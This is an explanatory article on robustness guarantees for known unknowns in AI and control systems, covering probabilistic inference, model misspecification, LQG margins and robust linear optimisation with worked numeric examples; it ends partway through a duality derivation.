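# Robustness guarantees for known unknowns in AI systems: probabilistic inference and robust optimisation

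## What a known unknown is, and what a robustness guarantee promises

In artificial intelligence, a robustness guarantee is a proved statement that a system will keep some desired property, such as stopping before it hits an obstacle, as long as disturbances stay within stated limits. Engineers want such guarantees for systems that act on uncertain information, such as a driverless car with an imprecise range sensor or a power grid that draws on wind nobody can forecast exactly. Most of the mathematics comes from two fields. Probabilistic inference describes uncertain quantities by probability distributions and works out what observations imply about them. Robust optimisation looks for decisions that stay acceptable under the worst values the uncertain quantities can take. Both begin with a list of what is uncertain, and the items on that list are the "known unknowns".

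### Dietterich's distinction

The term in this sense comes from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in October 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Dietterich defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that the system's models do not capture.

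An unknown is "known" in this sense if the system's model represents it. If a car's software contains a variable for range error but none for the state of the road, range error is a known unknown and ice is an unknown unknown, even if every engineer on the project knows that roads can be icy. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) drew separate regions for the "known universe" of what the designer knows and the "modeled universe" of what the system's own features can represent.

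Dietterich uses two old problems from AI research to explain why nobody can build a complete model. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. A car engine will start only if it has fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tailpipe, and the list has no natural end. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. He also argues that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could write it. In machine learning, the error rate grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data before it predicted anything well.

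Dietterich also told the history of AI in these terms. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked mostly on "known knowns", fully specified worlds such as chess, where any remaining uncertainty came from unfinished computation. From about 1980 they took on problems like medical diagnosis, where the disease is hidden and the symptoms only suggest it, and probability theory became the standard tool. He thought a third period, of unknown unknowns, had just begun.

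Dietterich listed four ideas for known unknowns: robust optimisation; regularisation, which penalises complex models so that they do not memorise their training data; risk-sensitive objectives, which give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does; and robust inference, which looks for conclusions that survive errors in the probabilities. In the abstract of a later talk in Edinburgh, Dietterich (2018) made his strongest claim for them, that probabilistic inference and robust optimisation "can provide robustness guarantees" for known unknowns. For unknown unknowns, he offered approaches such as anomaly detection in the same abstract, and mentioned guarantees for only one special case.

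### Two neighbouring distinctions

The distinction between known and unknown unknowns differs from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) spoke of risk where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, and of uncertainty where they do not, usually because the case is too unusual to group with others. A manufacturer who guesses at next year's demand faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, yet demand is a known unknown because the manufacturer can name it, put limits on it and plan around it. Knight also mentions, "for completeness", something closer to unknown unknowns: events so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call them errors of judgment.

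Statisticians and machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. More information can reduce only the epistemic kind. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the toss, but a dictionary would settle what the word means. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out that the boundary between the two kinds depends on the model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the distinction too simple for the many purposes researchers use it for.

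This quarrel matters less for guarantees than one might expect, because both kinds of uncertainty lie inside the model. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers can quantify either kind and carry it through to an estimate of risk. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), also about automated driving, uses a third term, ontological uncertainty, for what the model leaves out altogether, and equates it with the unknown unknown. Such an omission gives no warning. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that a factor missing from the analysis does not widen the error bars, because the analyst computed them without it.

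### The parts of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee is a conditional statement with three parts. The threat model is the condition, which states explicitly which disturbances, errors or attacks the guarantee covers. The property is what holds under that condition, for instance that the car stops in time. The strength is whether the property holds always or with at least a stated probability, usually written as 1−δ, where δ is the maximum acceptable failure probability.

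The term "threat model" comes from computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) stress in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that a threat model in that field also states what a system is not built to withstand. They find that AI researchers have worked more on positive guarantees than on these negative ones. They suggest that, ideally, anyone who thinks of a new threat could check a short section of the specification to see whether the guarantee covers it.

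When the threat model describes errors by a probability distribution, that distribution is a noise model. A designer who has no such distribution may still be able to name an uncertainty set, the set of values that a quantity could take, with no probabilities attached. Between the two lies the ambiguity set, a set of distributions of which one is the true one. Each gives its own form of guarantee. Write x for the decision and z for whatever is uncertain:

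- **Every value in a set:** x is safe for every z in the uncertainty set.
- **One distribution:** x is safe with probability at least 1−δ when z follows the noise model.
- **Every distribution in a set:** x is safe with probability at least 1−δ whichever member of the ambiguity set z follows.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out the same three attitudes for the problem of minimising a loss and describe the weaknesses of the simpler two. Planning with one distribution, which dates from work by Beale and by Dantzig in 1955, can be sensitive to errors in that distribution, and people rarely know it exactly. Planning for every value in a set, which Soyster proposed in 1973, needs less information, but it treats rare and common values alike and can be far too cautious. Working with a set of distributions is a compromise that includes the other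 two as special cases. If the ambiguity set has one member, this is planning with a single noise model. If it contains every distribution over some uncertainty set, it includes those that put all their weight on one bad value, so the decision has to be safe for every value in the uncertainty set.

### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes without delay and slows at 7 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, 400/14, or 28.6 m. The car's computer has only a sensor reading of the gap to the obstacle, which equals the true gap plus an error. How large must the reading be before the computer may treat the true gap as long enough to stop in?

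The nominal answer, which treats the reading as exact, is 28.6 m. This is a poor answer because, if the sensor errs equally often in both directions, a gap that is a centimetre too short will pass the test nearly half the time.

Now suppose the error never exceeds 1 m. The true gap is then at least the reading minus 1 m, so any reading of 29.6 m or more is enough. This guarantee holds for every value in a set.

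Suppose instead that the error follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m, and that the designer accepts a risk of one in a thousand. A Gaussian quantity exceeds its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations with that probability, so the margin is 3.09 × 0.5, about 1.5 m, and the required reading is 30.1 m. This means that if the gap is too short, the chance that the reading still reaches 30.1 m is at most one in a thousand. Calculating the chance that the gap is too short, given a reading of 30.1 m, would also require knowing how often short gaps occur.

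The guarantee that always holds requires 29.6 m, while the one that holds 999 times in 1,000 requires 30.1 m. The stronger guarantee requires a shorter distance because it rests on a stronger premise, that the error never exceeds 1 m. A Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m overshoots by more than 1 m about once in 44 readings, so if the Gaussian noise model is right, the 1 m bound is false. Comparing two guarantees therefore means comparing their threat models as well as their strength.

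If the designer knows the mean and the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the ambiguity set is every distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m. Cantelli's inequality applies to this case. For an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it states that the probability of overshooting by λ or more is at most σ²/(σ² + λ²). *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the inequality to limit the risk that a learning agent incurs too high a cost. Setting the bound equal to δ gives λ = σ√(1/δ − 1). With δ at one in a thousand, λ is 0.5 × √999, or 15.8 m, and the required reading rises to 44.4 m.

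The margin has to be this large because, as Tangri and Calliess note, mean and variance alone support no tighter bound. For example, a sensor could read 1.6 cm short 999 times in 1,000 and 15.8 m long once in 1,000. Its mean error would be zero and its standard deviation 0.5 m, as the designer assumed. A sensor that occasionally locks on to the wrong object might behave a little like this, and the extra 14 m is needed because the designer has not ruled out such behaviour.

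A designer can often rule out some of it. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015), a paper on electricity grids, works with families of distributions between the Gaussian and the completely free case, for example those with a single peak. The same inequalities, applied to the car, give these required readings in metres:

| Assumed shape of the error (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 m) | Risk 1 in 100 | Risk 1 in 1,000 | Risk 1 in 1,000,000 |
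|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29.7 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Single peak, symmetric | 30.9 | 36.0 | 264.3 |
| Single peak | 31.9 | 39.1 | 361.9 |
| Any shape | 33.5 | 44.4 | 528.6 |

The choice of distribution family hardly matters at a risk of one in a hundred, but it determines nearly all of the result at one in a million. The Gaussian row makes extreme safety seem to require almost no sacrifice. That result depends on an assumption about very rare errors, the part of a noise model that is hardest to check with data. A designer would need several million readings to test it.

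### When the premise is false

Misspecification means that the true process lies outside everything the model allows. It can be as ordinary as rain doubling the sensor's standard deviation to 1 m. The Gaussian margin of 1.5 m then covers only about one and a half standard deviations, and a gap that is slightly too short passes the test about 6 times in 100 instead of once in 1,000. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that learning from data normally proceeds as if the model were correctly specified. Quantifying doubt about that assumption would require expressing uncertainty about which class of models is right, and they do not think this is feasible in practice. In their example, one can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses and attach a confidence interval, but the interval is of little use if somebody may swap the coin or if "invalid" becomes a possible result.

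So far the braking rate has been a fixed 7 m/s², which no real car achieves on every stop. Suppose the designer lets it lie anywhere between 6 and 8 m/s² and keeps the 1 m bound on the sensor error. Safety then depends on the weakest braking, 6 m/s², at which the car needs 33.3 m to stop. With the sensor margin, the reading must be at least 34.3 m. That is 4.7 m more than before, and the extra distance applies on every approach, even when the brakes achieve 8 m/s². This also means planning for the weakest braking and the worst sensor error to occur together. Designers who find this too pessimistic can set a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how much may go wrong at once.

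Then the car meets ice, where it slows at 2 m/s² and needs 100 m to stop. Even with a true gap of 44.4 m, the largest of the one-in-a-thousand figures, it would reach the obstacle still moving at about 15 m/s. The proofs remain correct and none of the guarantees is broken, because each has the form "if the braking rate is such-and-such, then the car stops", and on ice the "if" is false.

The designer can respond in three ways. The first is to leave the mathematics alone and write "dry roads only" into the threat model, which is the kind of negative guarantee that Hall and colleagues ask for. Someone then has to keep the car off icy roads. The second is to widen the braking interval to 2–8 m/s², which raises the required reading to 101 m in all weathers. The third is to give the system a variable for the road surface, so that it keeps the long gap only when it needs to. This turns ice from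 an unknown unknown into a known unknown. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which is about the security of AI agents, says that people can convert some unknown unknowns into unknowns that they can name, bound and monitor, but cannot eliminate the rest. The road-surface variable needs its own sensor, which will sometimes misclassify black ice as wet tarmac, so the designer has to write a threat model for that too.

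## Guarantees from a probability model of the noise

To calculate the chance that the gap is too short given a particular reading, the stopping car's computer needs a probability distribution for the gaps themselves as well as the noise model. Dietterich describes the standard method, which is to identify the uncertain variables, define a joint probability distribution over them, and condition on what the system observes.

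### From a reading to a decision

Write g for the true gap and y for the reading. The joint distribution is the product of two parts. The prior, p(g), describes which gaps occur before any reading arrives. The likelihood, p(y | g), describes which readings each gap produces, so it contains the noise model. Conditioning on a reading means discarding every combination with a different reading and rescaling the rest so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the posterior, and the formula for it is Bayes' rule:

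p(g | y) = p(g) × p(y | g) / p(y)

Suppose the prior for the gap is Gaussian with mean 30 m and standard deviation 2 m, the sensor error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 m, and the reading is 28 m. Bayes' rule then averages the prior mean and the reading, weighting each by one over its variance, which is 1/4 for the prior and 1 for the reading. The posterior mean is (0.25 × 30 + 1 × 28)/1.25 = 28.4 m. The posterior variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8 m², so the standard deviation is 0.89 m. The gap exceeds 28.4 − 3.09 × 0.89, about 25.6 m, with probability 99.9%.

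At 20 m/s the car needs 28.6 m to stop, and under this posterior the probability that the gap is shorter than that is about 58%. One way to choose an action is to assign a utility to each outcome and maximise expected utility. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down early, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a collision exceeds one in a thousand. Another way is to impose a chance constraint, which requires the car to be able to stop in time with probability at least 1−δ and doesn't assign a utility to the collision. If δ is one in a thousand, the stopping distance can be at most 25.6 m, which limits the speed to 18.9 m/s.

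The two rules set the same threshold here, but they differ in how they treat the severity of a failure. A chance constraint treats a gap that is 1 cm too short and one that is 10 m too short as the same failure. It also limits the probability of failure only for each decision separately. If a car makes 1,000 independent approaches, each with the maximum allowed probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

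Chance constraints are popular partly because the Gaussian case is easy to compute. If x is the decision and the coefficients a are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the constraint a·x ≤ b holds with probability at least 99.9% exactly when μ·x + 3.09√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b. The square-root term is a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty, and the new constraint is convex, so standard solvers can handle it.

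### What the posterior guarantees

The 99.9% bound is calibrated on average over the assumed model. If gaps follow the prior and errors follow the noise model, the computed bound will, over the long run, exceed the true gap in one of every 1,000 approaches.

This does not hold for each gap separately. The bound fails for about 1 in 3,600 readings when the true gap is 30 m, 7 in 1,000 when it is 26 m, and about 25 in 1,000 when it is 24 m. The average is still right because the bound fails more often on short gaps, where failures do most harm, and less often on long ones. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows more generally that no prior with any spread can guarantee this kind of validity if the true value is fixed instead of drawn from the prior. The earlier rule, to accept only readings of 30.1 m or more, did hold for every gap that was too short.

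A wrong prior does less damage as readings accumulate. After 100 readings, the prior in the example has a weight of 0.25, against 100 for the readings. A wrong likelihood is worse because more data generally does not help, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

### The Kalman filter

A moving car needs a new estimate several times a second. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It repeats the calculation above in two steps. Suppose the next reading comes 0.1 s later. The prediction step subtracts the 2 m the car has travelled, which gives 26.4 m. It also adds the variance of whatever the motion model leaves uncertain, say 0.09, so the variance rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The update step then treats this prediction as the prior. If the new reading is 26 m, the filter moves the estimate 0.89/(0.89 + 1), or 47%,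 of the way towards it. The new estimate is 26.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.69 m.

The filter computes the exact posterior if the motion and the readings are linear functions of the state and the noise is Gaussian, independent from one moment to the next, and of known variance. Its estimate then has the smallest expected squared error. If the noise is not Gaussian but the other conditions hold, the filter is still the best linear estimator, but its 99.9% bounds are no longer justified.

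Under these assumptions, the standard deviation does not depend on the readings. It would have been 0.69 m whether the new reading was 26 m or 60 m. This is convenient because an engineer could calculate every standard deviation before the car set off, but it also means that the filter's stated accuracy cannot be used to detect that the model is wrong.

### More data and false confidence

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses a noisy sensor to update its estimate of nearby obstacles and becomes more confident over time. The added confidence is justified only if the sensor's errors are as independent as the noise model assumes.

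If a sensor is mounted 1 m further back than the software assumes, its readings are 1 m too long on average. For a parked car whose true gap is 28 m, the posterior after 100 readings has a mean of about 29.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the estimate is ten standard deviations from the truth. From the ninth reading on, the 99.9% lower bound is more likely than not to exceed the true gap.

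Berk studied this kind of failure in 1966, and *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general result about it. Under the paper's conditions, the posterior concentrates on the distributions in the model that are closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true density/model density) over data from the true process. For the parked car, the closest distribution has a gap of 29 m. It matches the readings perfectly, so exposing the bias requires a separate measurement of the gap, such as one made with a tape measure, because no test on the readings alone can do it.

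Sometimes the estimate converges to the right value but its stated accuracy is wrong. If rain doubles the sensor's standard deviation to 2 m while the model still assumes 1 m, the estimate from 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, but the posterior's is 0.1 m. Jewson gives the general result that, under misspecification, Bayesian intervals no longer match the true spread of the estimate, even with unlimited data.

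The closest model can also be a poor guide to rare events, for the same reason that the car's required readings differed so much between distribution shapes. A Gaussian model fitted to enough data from a non-Gaussian distribution finds the true mean and standard deviation. But *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) calculates that, in the extreme case, the model can still understate the probability of a six-standard-deviation event by a factor of 14 million.

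The posterior may also never converge, as an example in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows. A coin example from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates how this can happen. The coin is fair, but the model allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Both are equally wrong, yet after 10,000 tosses there is at least a 32% chance that the posterior favours one of them by more than 10¹⁵ to 1.

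Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments use regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. The true relationship used four input variables. The method had to choose among, or average over, models with up to 50 or 100 variables, all of which assumed that every data point was equally noisy. But only half the points were noisy, and the rest lay exactly at zero with no noise. These easy points should have been harmless, since they lie exactly on the correct line.

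When the equal-noise assumption was true, standard Bayesian inference performed very well. When it was false, inference favoured needlessly complex models and overstated its accuracy. Over the first 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best available model. It eventually recovered, but later with 100 candidate variables than with 50, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it would never recover. This does not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, whose conditions are stricter than those for a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this, though practitioners use the model every day and its mistake was an ordinary one.

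### Brittleness

In simple problems, a slightly wrong model gives slightly wrong answers. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 91%. Small mistakes about the number of coins or their fairness barely change this figure.

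They then prove that the hope fails for continuous quantities. The distance between two distributions is measured by the largest difference in probability that they assign to the same event. For any model and any small distance from it, if the measurements are precise enough, some models within that distance give posterior answers at one end of the possible range and others give answers at the opposite end. This is true for any number of data points.

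In their example, the task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, given a single observation of 0.5. The original model contains a family of distributions and gives a posterior mean of 0.5. The altered model is the same, except that nearly every distribution has a very narrow notch around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower. Only the distributions with a mean close to 1 have no notch. The observation therefore rules out almost all the others, and the posterior mean jumps to nearly 1. The two models are almost indistinguishable by the chosen distance because the notch is so narrow.

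Owhadi and colleagues argue that a worst-case analysis of priors always adapts the worst case to the data. This is their reply to the obvious objection that nobody would write down such a model, least of all one with a notch exactly where the data later fell. They also try to exclude notches by requiring every distribution in the model to give the data roughly the same probability, within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the largest possible prior estimate of a certain probability is 0.5. With α = 1 it stays at 0.5 after the data arrive, but nothing can be learned, because every distribution gives the data the same probability. With α = 2 the largest possible posterior estimate is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

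Although these theorems do not show that typical modelling errors have such effects, they rule out the guarantee that any model within a small distance of the truth, in this sense of distance, gives nearly the right answer. A guarantee therefore needs a narrower threat model than "the model is nearly right". Owhadi and colleagues suggest, among other things, using coarser models and data, since the effect depends on very fine measurements. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem holds more generally and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

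### Repairs

The most direct remedy is a richer model. In the parked car, the designer can add a variable for the sensor's bias, with its own prior of mean zero and standard deviation 1 m. The posterior standard deviation of the gap then never falls below 0.89 m, however many readings arrive. Endless readings with a shared, unknown bias are therefore worth exactly as much as the single unbiased reading in the first example. This hierarchical model avoids understating the uncertainty, but only because the designer thought of bias. Jewson notes that even some very complex models may be misspecified, and that they take computing time and are harder to interpret. It also matters which part of the model is made richer. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, adding candidate variables made matters worse because the fault lay in the noise model.

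A tempered posterior keeps the model but gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power w below one. In the rain example, w = 1/4 restores the correct standard deviation of 0.2 m. Tempering does not help with the misplaced sensor, because it widens the interval but leaves its centre 1 m off. It is also hard to choose w without knowing what is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, picks the value that would have worked best for predicting each data point from the earlier ones. In their experiments with a misspecified model, SafeBayes needed only about twice as much data as with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. Choosing w by a standard Bayesian method failed badly. Jewson adds that a single w cannot in general correct the intervals for every parameter at once.

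Predictive checks test for the fault but do not correct for it. The designer generates artificial data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. In the rain example, the artificial readings scatter by 1 m and the real ones by 2 m, so 100 readings are enough to reveal the mismatch. Because the Kalman filter's standard deviation is fixed, engineers apply the same idea by monitoring the differences between predicted and actual readings. A check of this kind would not detect the misplaced sensor.

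Recent work has concentrated on a different kind of posterior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) addresses the problem that ordinary posteriors narrow down to a single member of the model even when no member fits. It proposes a posterior that seeks the weighted mixture of members that predicts best, and so keeps some spread if a mixture predicts better than any one member. In the rain example, the best mixture gives the gap a standard deviation of about 1.7 m, because this combines with the sensor noise of 1 m to produce the observed 2 m. That predicts the next reading well, but it greatly overstates the uncertainty about the gap, which 100 readings reduce to 0.2 m.

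Comparing the two posteriors may be more useful than using either alone. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this comparison for a seismic survey. The two posteriors were almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions, but they differed clearly when the positions were wrong, and the ordinary posterior was then overconfident near the sensors. The new posterior has been hard to compute because its definition gives no formula for its density. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that standard sampling algorithms can use.

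### Doyle's counterexample

A wrong estimate can do further harm in a control system, because the estimate determines the next command, the command changes the system, and a small modelling error can grow with every cycle. The standard design in the 1960s and 1970s was the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. It feeds a Kalman filter's estimate into a rule that minimises an expected quadratic cost, and it is optimal if the model is correct. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design* that it was used in the space programme and aircraft design, where good models were often available.

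Engineers also want a stability margin, meaning that the system stays stable if, say, the motor is somewhat stronger or weaker than the model assumes. When the controller can measure the whole state directly, the quadratic rule keeps the system stable even if the response to commands falls by half or increases without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed with a Kalman filter in the loop, although many engineers had hoped for something similar.

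Doyle's proof is a single example with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the motor divided by its strength in the model, so m = 1 when the model is right. The system becomes unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The parameter q is the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbance relative to the sensor noise. With q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10, so a motor just over 1% too strong destabilises the system. Larger values of q and σ shrink this margin towards zero, and even the most favourable values allow the motor to be only 6.25% too strong.

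The Gaussian noise model doesn't protect against an error in the motor's strength, because it assumes that disturbances are independent of the commands, while this error is proportional to each command and feeds back through the loop. In this example, assuming more noise reduces the margin, although designers customarily do so to make a design more cautious. Doyle suggested that adding a suitable kind of fictitious noise to the filter's design might help, but the noise model would then be a tuning device rather than a description of the world.

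The result was part of a wider change that Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, date to 1975 at MIT, after disappointing attempts to apply LQG to realistic problems. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Over the next few years, control theorists turned to designs that tolerate any model error up to a stated size. The central tool is the small-gain theorem. If the unknown part of the system amplifies signals by at most a factor ε, and the rest of the loop amplifies them by less than 1/ε, then a signal shrinks each time it goes round, and the loop is stable whatever the unknown part is. H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, is a method for designing controllers that keep the amplification in the rest of the loop low, even at the frequency where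 it is highest.

Planning for an adversary who concentrates all the noise at the worst frequency allows one method to handle both noise and model error. Doyle (1996) concedes in *Robust and optimal control* that this approach would otherwise seem misguided. By then Fernando Paganini had found a less pessimistic way to handle both, by replacing random noise with the set of all signals that pass a statistical test for randomness.

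## Guarantees against every value in a bounded set

In robust optimisation, a plan must tolerate any error up to a stated size, a requirement control theorists had already placed on controllers. In 1973, Soyster proposed planning for every value in a set, but researchers ignored the idea for over two decades, according to Nemirovski (2012) in *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*. Interest revived around 1997. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) attribute the revival to new theory, faster computers and better algorithms for convex problems.

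### The robust counterpart

A linear programme chooses numbers x₁, …, xₙ to minimise a cost c·x subject to constraints such as a·x ≤ b. The coefficients in a might be the weights of goods or the yields of a chemical process, which somebody has measured or forecast. If the designer knows only that a lies in an uncertainty set U, the robust counterpart replaces the constraint with a stricter one:

a·x ≤ b for every a in U

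An uncertain cost needs no separate treatment. The designer minimises a new variable t and requires c·x ≤ t for every possible c.

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) lists three assumptions behind this definition. The decision-maker must choose x before the true data are known, is responsible for the consequences only if the data lie in U, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation when they do. The second assumption makes U the threat model, because the guarantee covers only data in U.

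A robust plan can differ in kind from the nominal one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust linear Optimization* gives the example of a drug company that can extract an active agent from either of two raw materials. The agent costs $10,000 per gram from the first and $9,995 from the second, so the nominal plan uses only the second. But the agent content varies by 0.5% in the first material and by 2% in the second. At the lowest contents, a gram costs $10,050 from the first and $10,199 from the second, so the robust plan uses only the first. The robust plan guarantees a profit of $8,295. The nominal plan would earn $8,820 at the nominal content, but it leaves no agent to spare, so it falls short whenever the content is lower. In the example this happens half the time, and the profit then drops to $6,929.

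### The NETLIB study

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public library that researchers use to test optimisation software. NETLIB doesn't record how accurate its data are, so they had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. They treated equality constraints and simple coefficients (fractions with denominators up to 100) as exact, and the remaining coefficients, such as −84.644257, as uncertain (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002, *Robust optimization*). They solved each problem with the nominal data, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still satisfied the constraints.

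In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in 6 of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the problem PILOT4. The manual chapter gives the number of problems as 94, but the original study, the 2002 paper and the 2009 book all give 90.

One constraint of PILOT4 shows how this can happen. It requires a large exact term minus several uncertain ones to be at least 23.4. At the nominal solution the exact term is 104,958.3 and the uncertain terms add up to 104,934.9, so the constraint holds with nothing to spare. If the uncertain coefficients are all 0.1% too low, the uncertain terms grow by 105 and the constraint fails by about 450% of its right-hand side. With independent random errors of up to 0.1%, it fails half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases. (The 2002 paper gives the size of these errors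 as 0.01%, but the coefficients produce a 450% violation only at 0.1%.)

The percentages depend partly on how the modeller wrote the constraint. If the large exact term were on the right-hand side, the same shortfall of 105 would be a 0.1% violation. The shortfall might be harmless in a rough economic forecast, but not in a process that cannot use more of a material than it has produced.

A separate study of the same library supports the view that how a problem is written matters. *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Numbers for Linear Optimization* (2002) measured how close each problem was to becoming unsolvable after a tiny change in its data. By this measure, 72% of the problems were ill-conditioned, but only 19% remained so after standard pre-processing.

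When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replaced the nominal solutions with robust ones that tolerate errors of 0.1%, the objective never worsened by more than 1%. This is likely because large linear programmes often have many nearly optimal solutions, some of which leave a little slack in the constraints that small errors could otherwise violate.

### Box, ellipsoid and budget

The result depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose a lorry is to carry three items with nominal weights of 10, 20 and 30 kg, and each weight may be wrong by up to 10%. The largest errors are then 1, 2 and 3 kg. Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the actual errors as fractions of these maximums. The lorry needs the following capacity:

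| Uncertainty set | Errors it allows | Capacity needed (kg) | Type of robust problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | All errors are zero | 60 | Linear |
| Box | Each error lies between −1 and 1 | 66 | Linear |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | The squares of the errors add up to at most Ω² | 63.7 | Conic quadratic |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | As for the box, and the sizes of the errors add up to at most Γ | 63 | Linear |
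| Budget, Γ = 2 | As above | 65 | Linear |

Soyster's method in effect uses the box, whose worst case has every item at its heaviest at once. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this case "extremely conservative" and recommend ellipsoids instead. For the lorry, the ellipsoid adds a margin of Ω√(1² + 2² + 3²), or 3.7 kg when Ω = 1. The Gaussian chance constraint gives the same formula with 3.09 in place of Ω, but the ellipsoid does not require a probability distribution.

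The 2002 paper compares the two shapes on an antenna made of 40 rings. The task was to choose a weight for each ring so that the antenna's response stayed between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and was as small as possible elsewhere. The nominal design kept the unwanted response down to 0.018, but only if each weight was exact. With random errors of 0.1% in the weights, the unwanted response was between 97 and 536 in 100 simulated antennas. Under the same errors, a design based on the box kept it at 0.110 and one based on an ellipsoid at about 0.065. Raising the errors to 2% barely changed either design's response. The ellipsoid therefore gave nearly the same protection as the box with a much smaller unwanted response, although that response was still over three times what the nominal design would produce with exact weights.

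Ellipsoids turn a linear programme into a conic quadratic one, which solvers handle well unless some decisions have to be whole numbers, as in scheduling or routing. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) proposed the budget of uncertainty, Γ, partly to avoid this difficulty. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's box. Γ can also be fractional. With Γ = 1.5, the lorry has to allow for the full error of the heaviest item and half that of the next, which makes 64 kg.

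### Why the budgeted problem stays linear

The budgeted constraint is unmanageable when written out directly. With 200 uncertain coefficients and Γ = 34, there are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose which coefficients take their worst values, and the decision has to satisfy the constraint for all of them. Linear programming duality reduces this to a short list of constraints.

For a given decision x, let dⱼ be the most that the error in coefficient j can add to the left-hand side, which is the largest error in the coefficient times |xⱼ|. A small linear programme gives the worst case under the budget by maximising Σdⱼuⱼ over fractions uⱼ between 0 and 1 that add up to at most Γ.

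The dual of this programme picks numbers z and pⱼ, none of them negative and with z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every j, so as to minimise Γz + Σpⱼ. Any such choice gives an upper limit on the damage:

Σdⱼuⱼ ≤ Σ(z + pⱼ)uⱼ ≤ Γz + Σpⱼ

The first step holds because z + pⱼ is at least dⱼ, and the second because the uⱼ add up to at most Γ and none exceeds 1. The duality theorem adds that the lowest such limit equals the worst damage exactly. The designer can therefore replace the budgeted constraint with

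a·x + Γz + Σpⱼ ≤ b, where z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every j,

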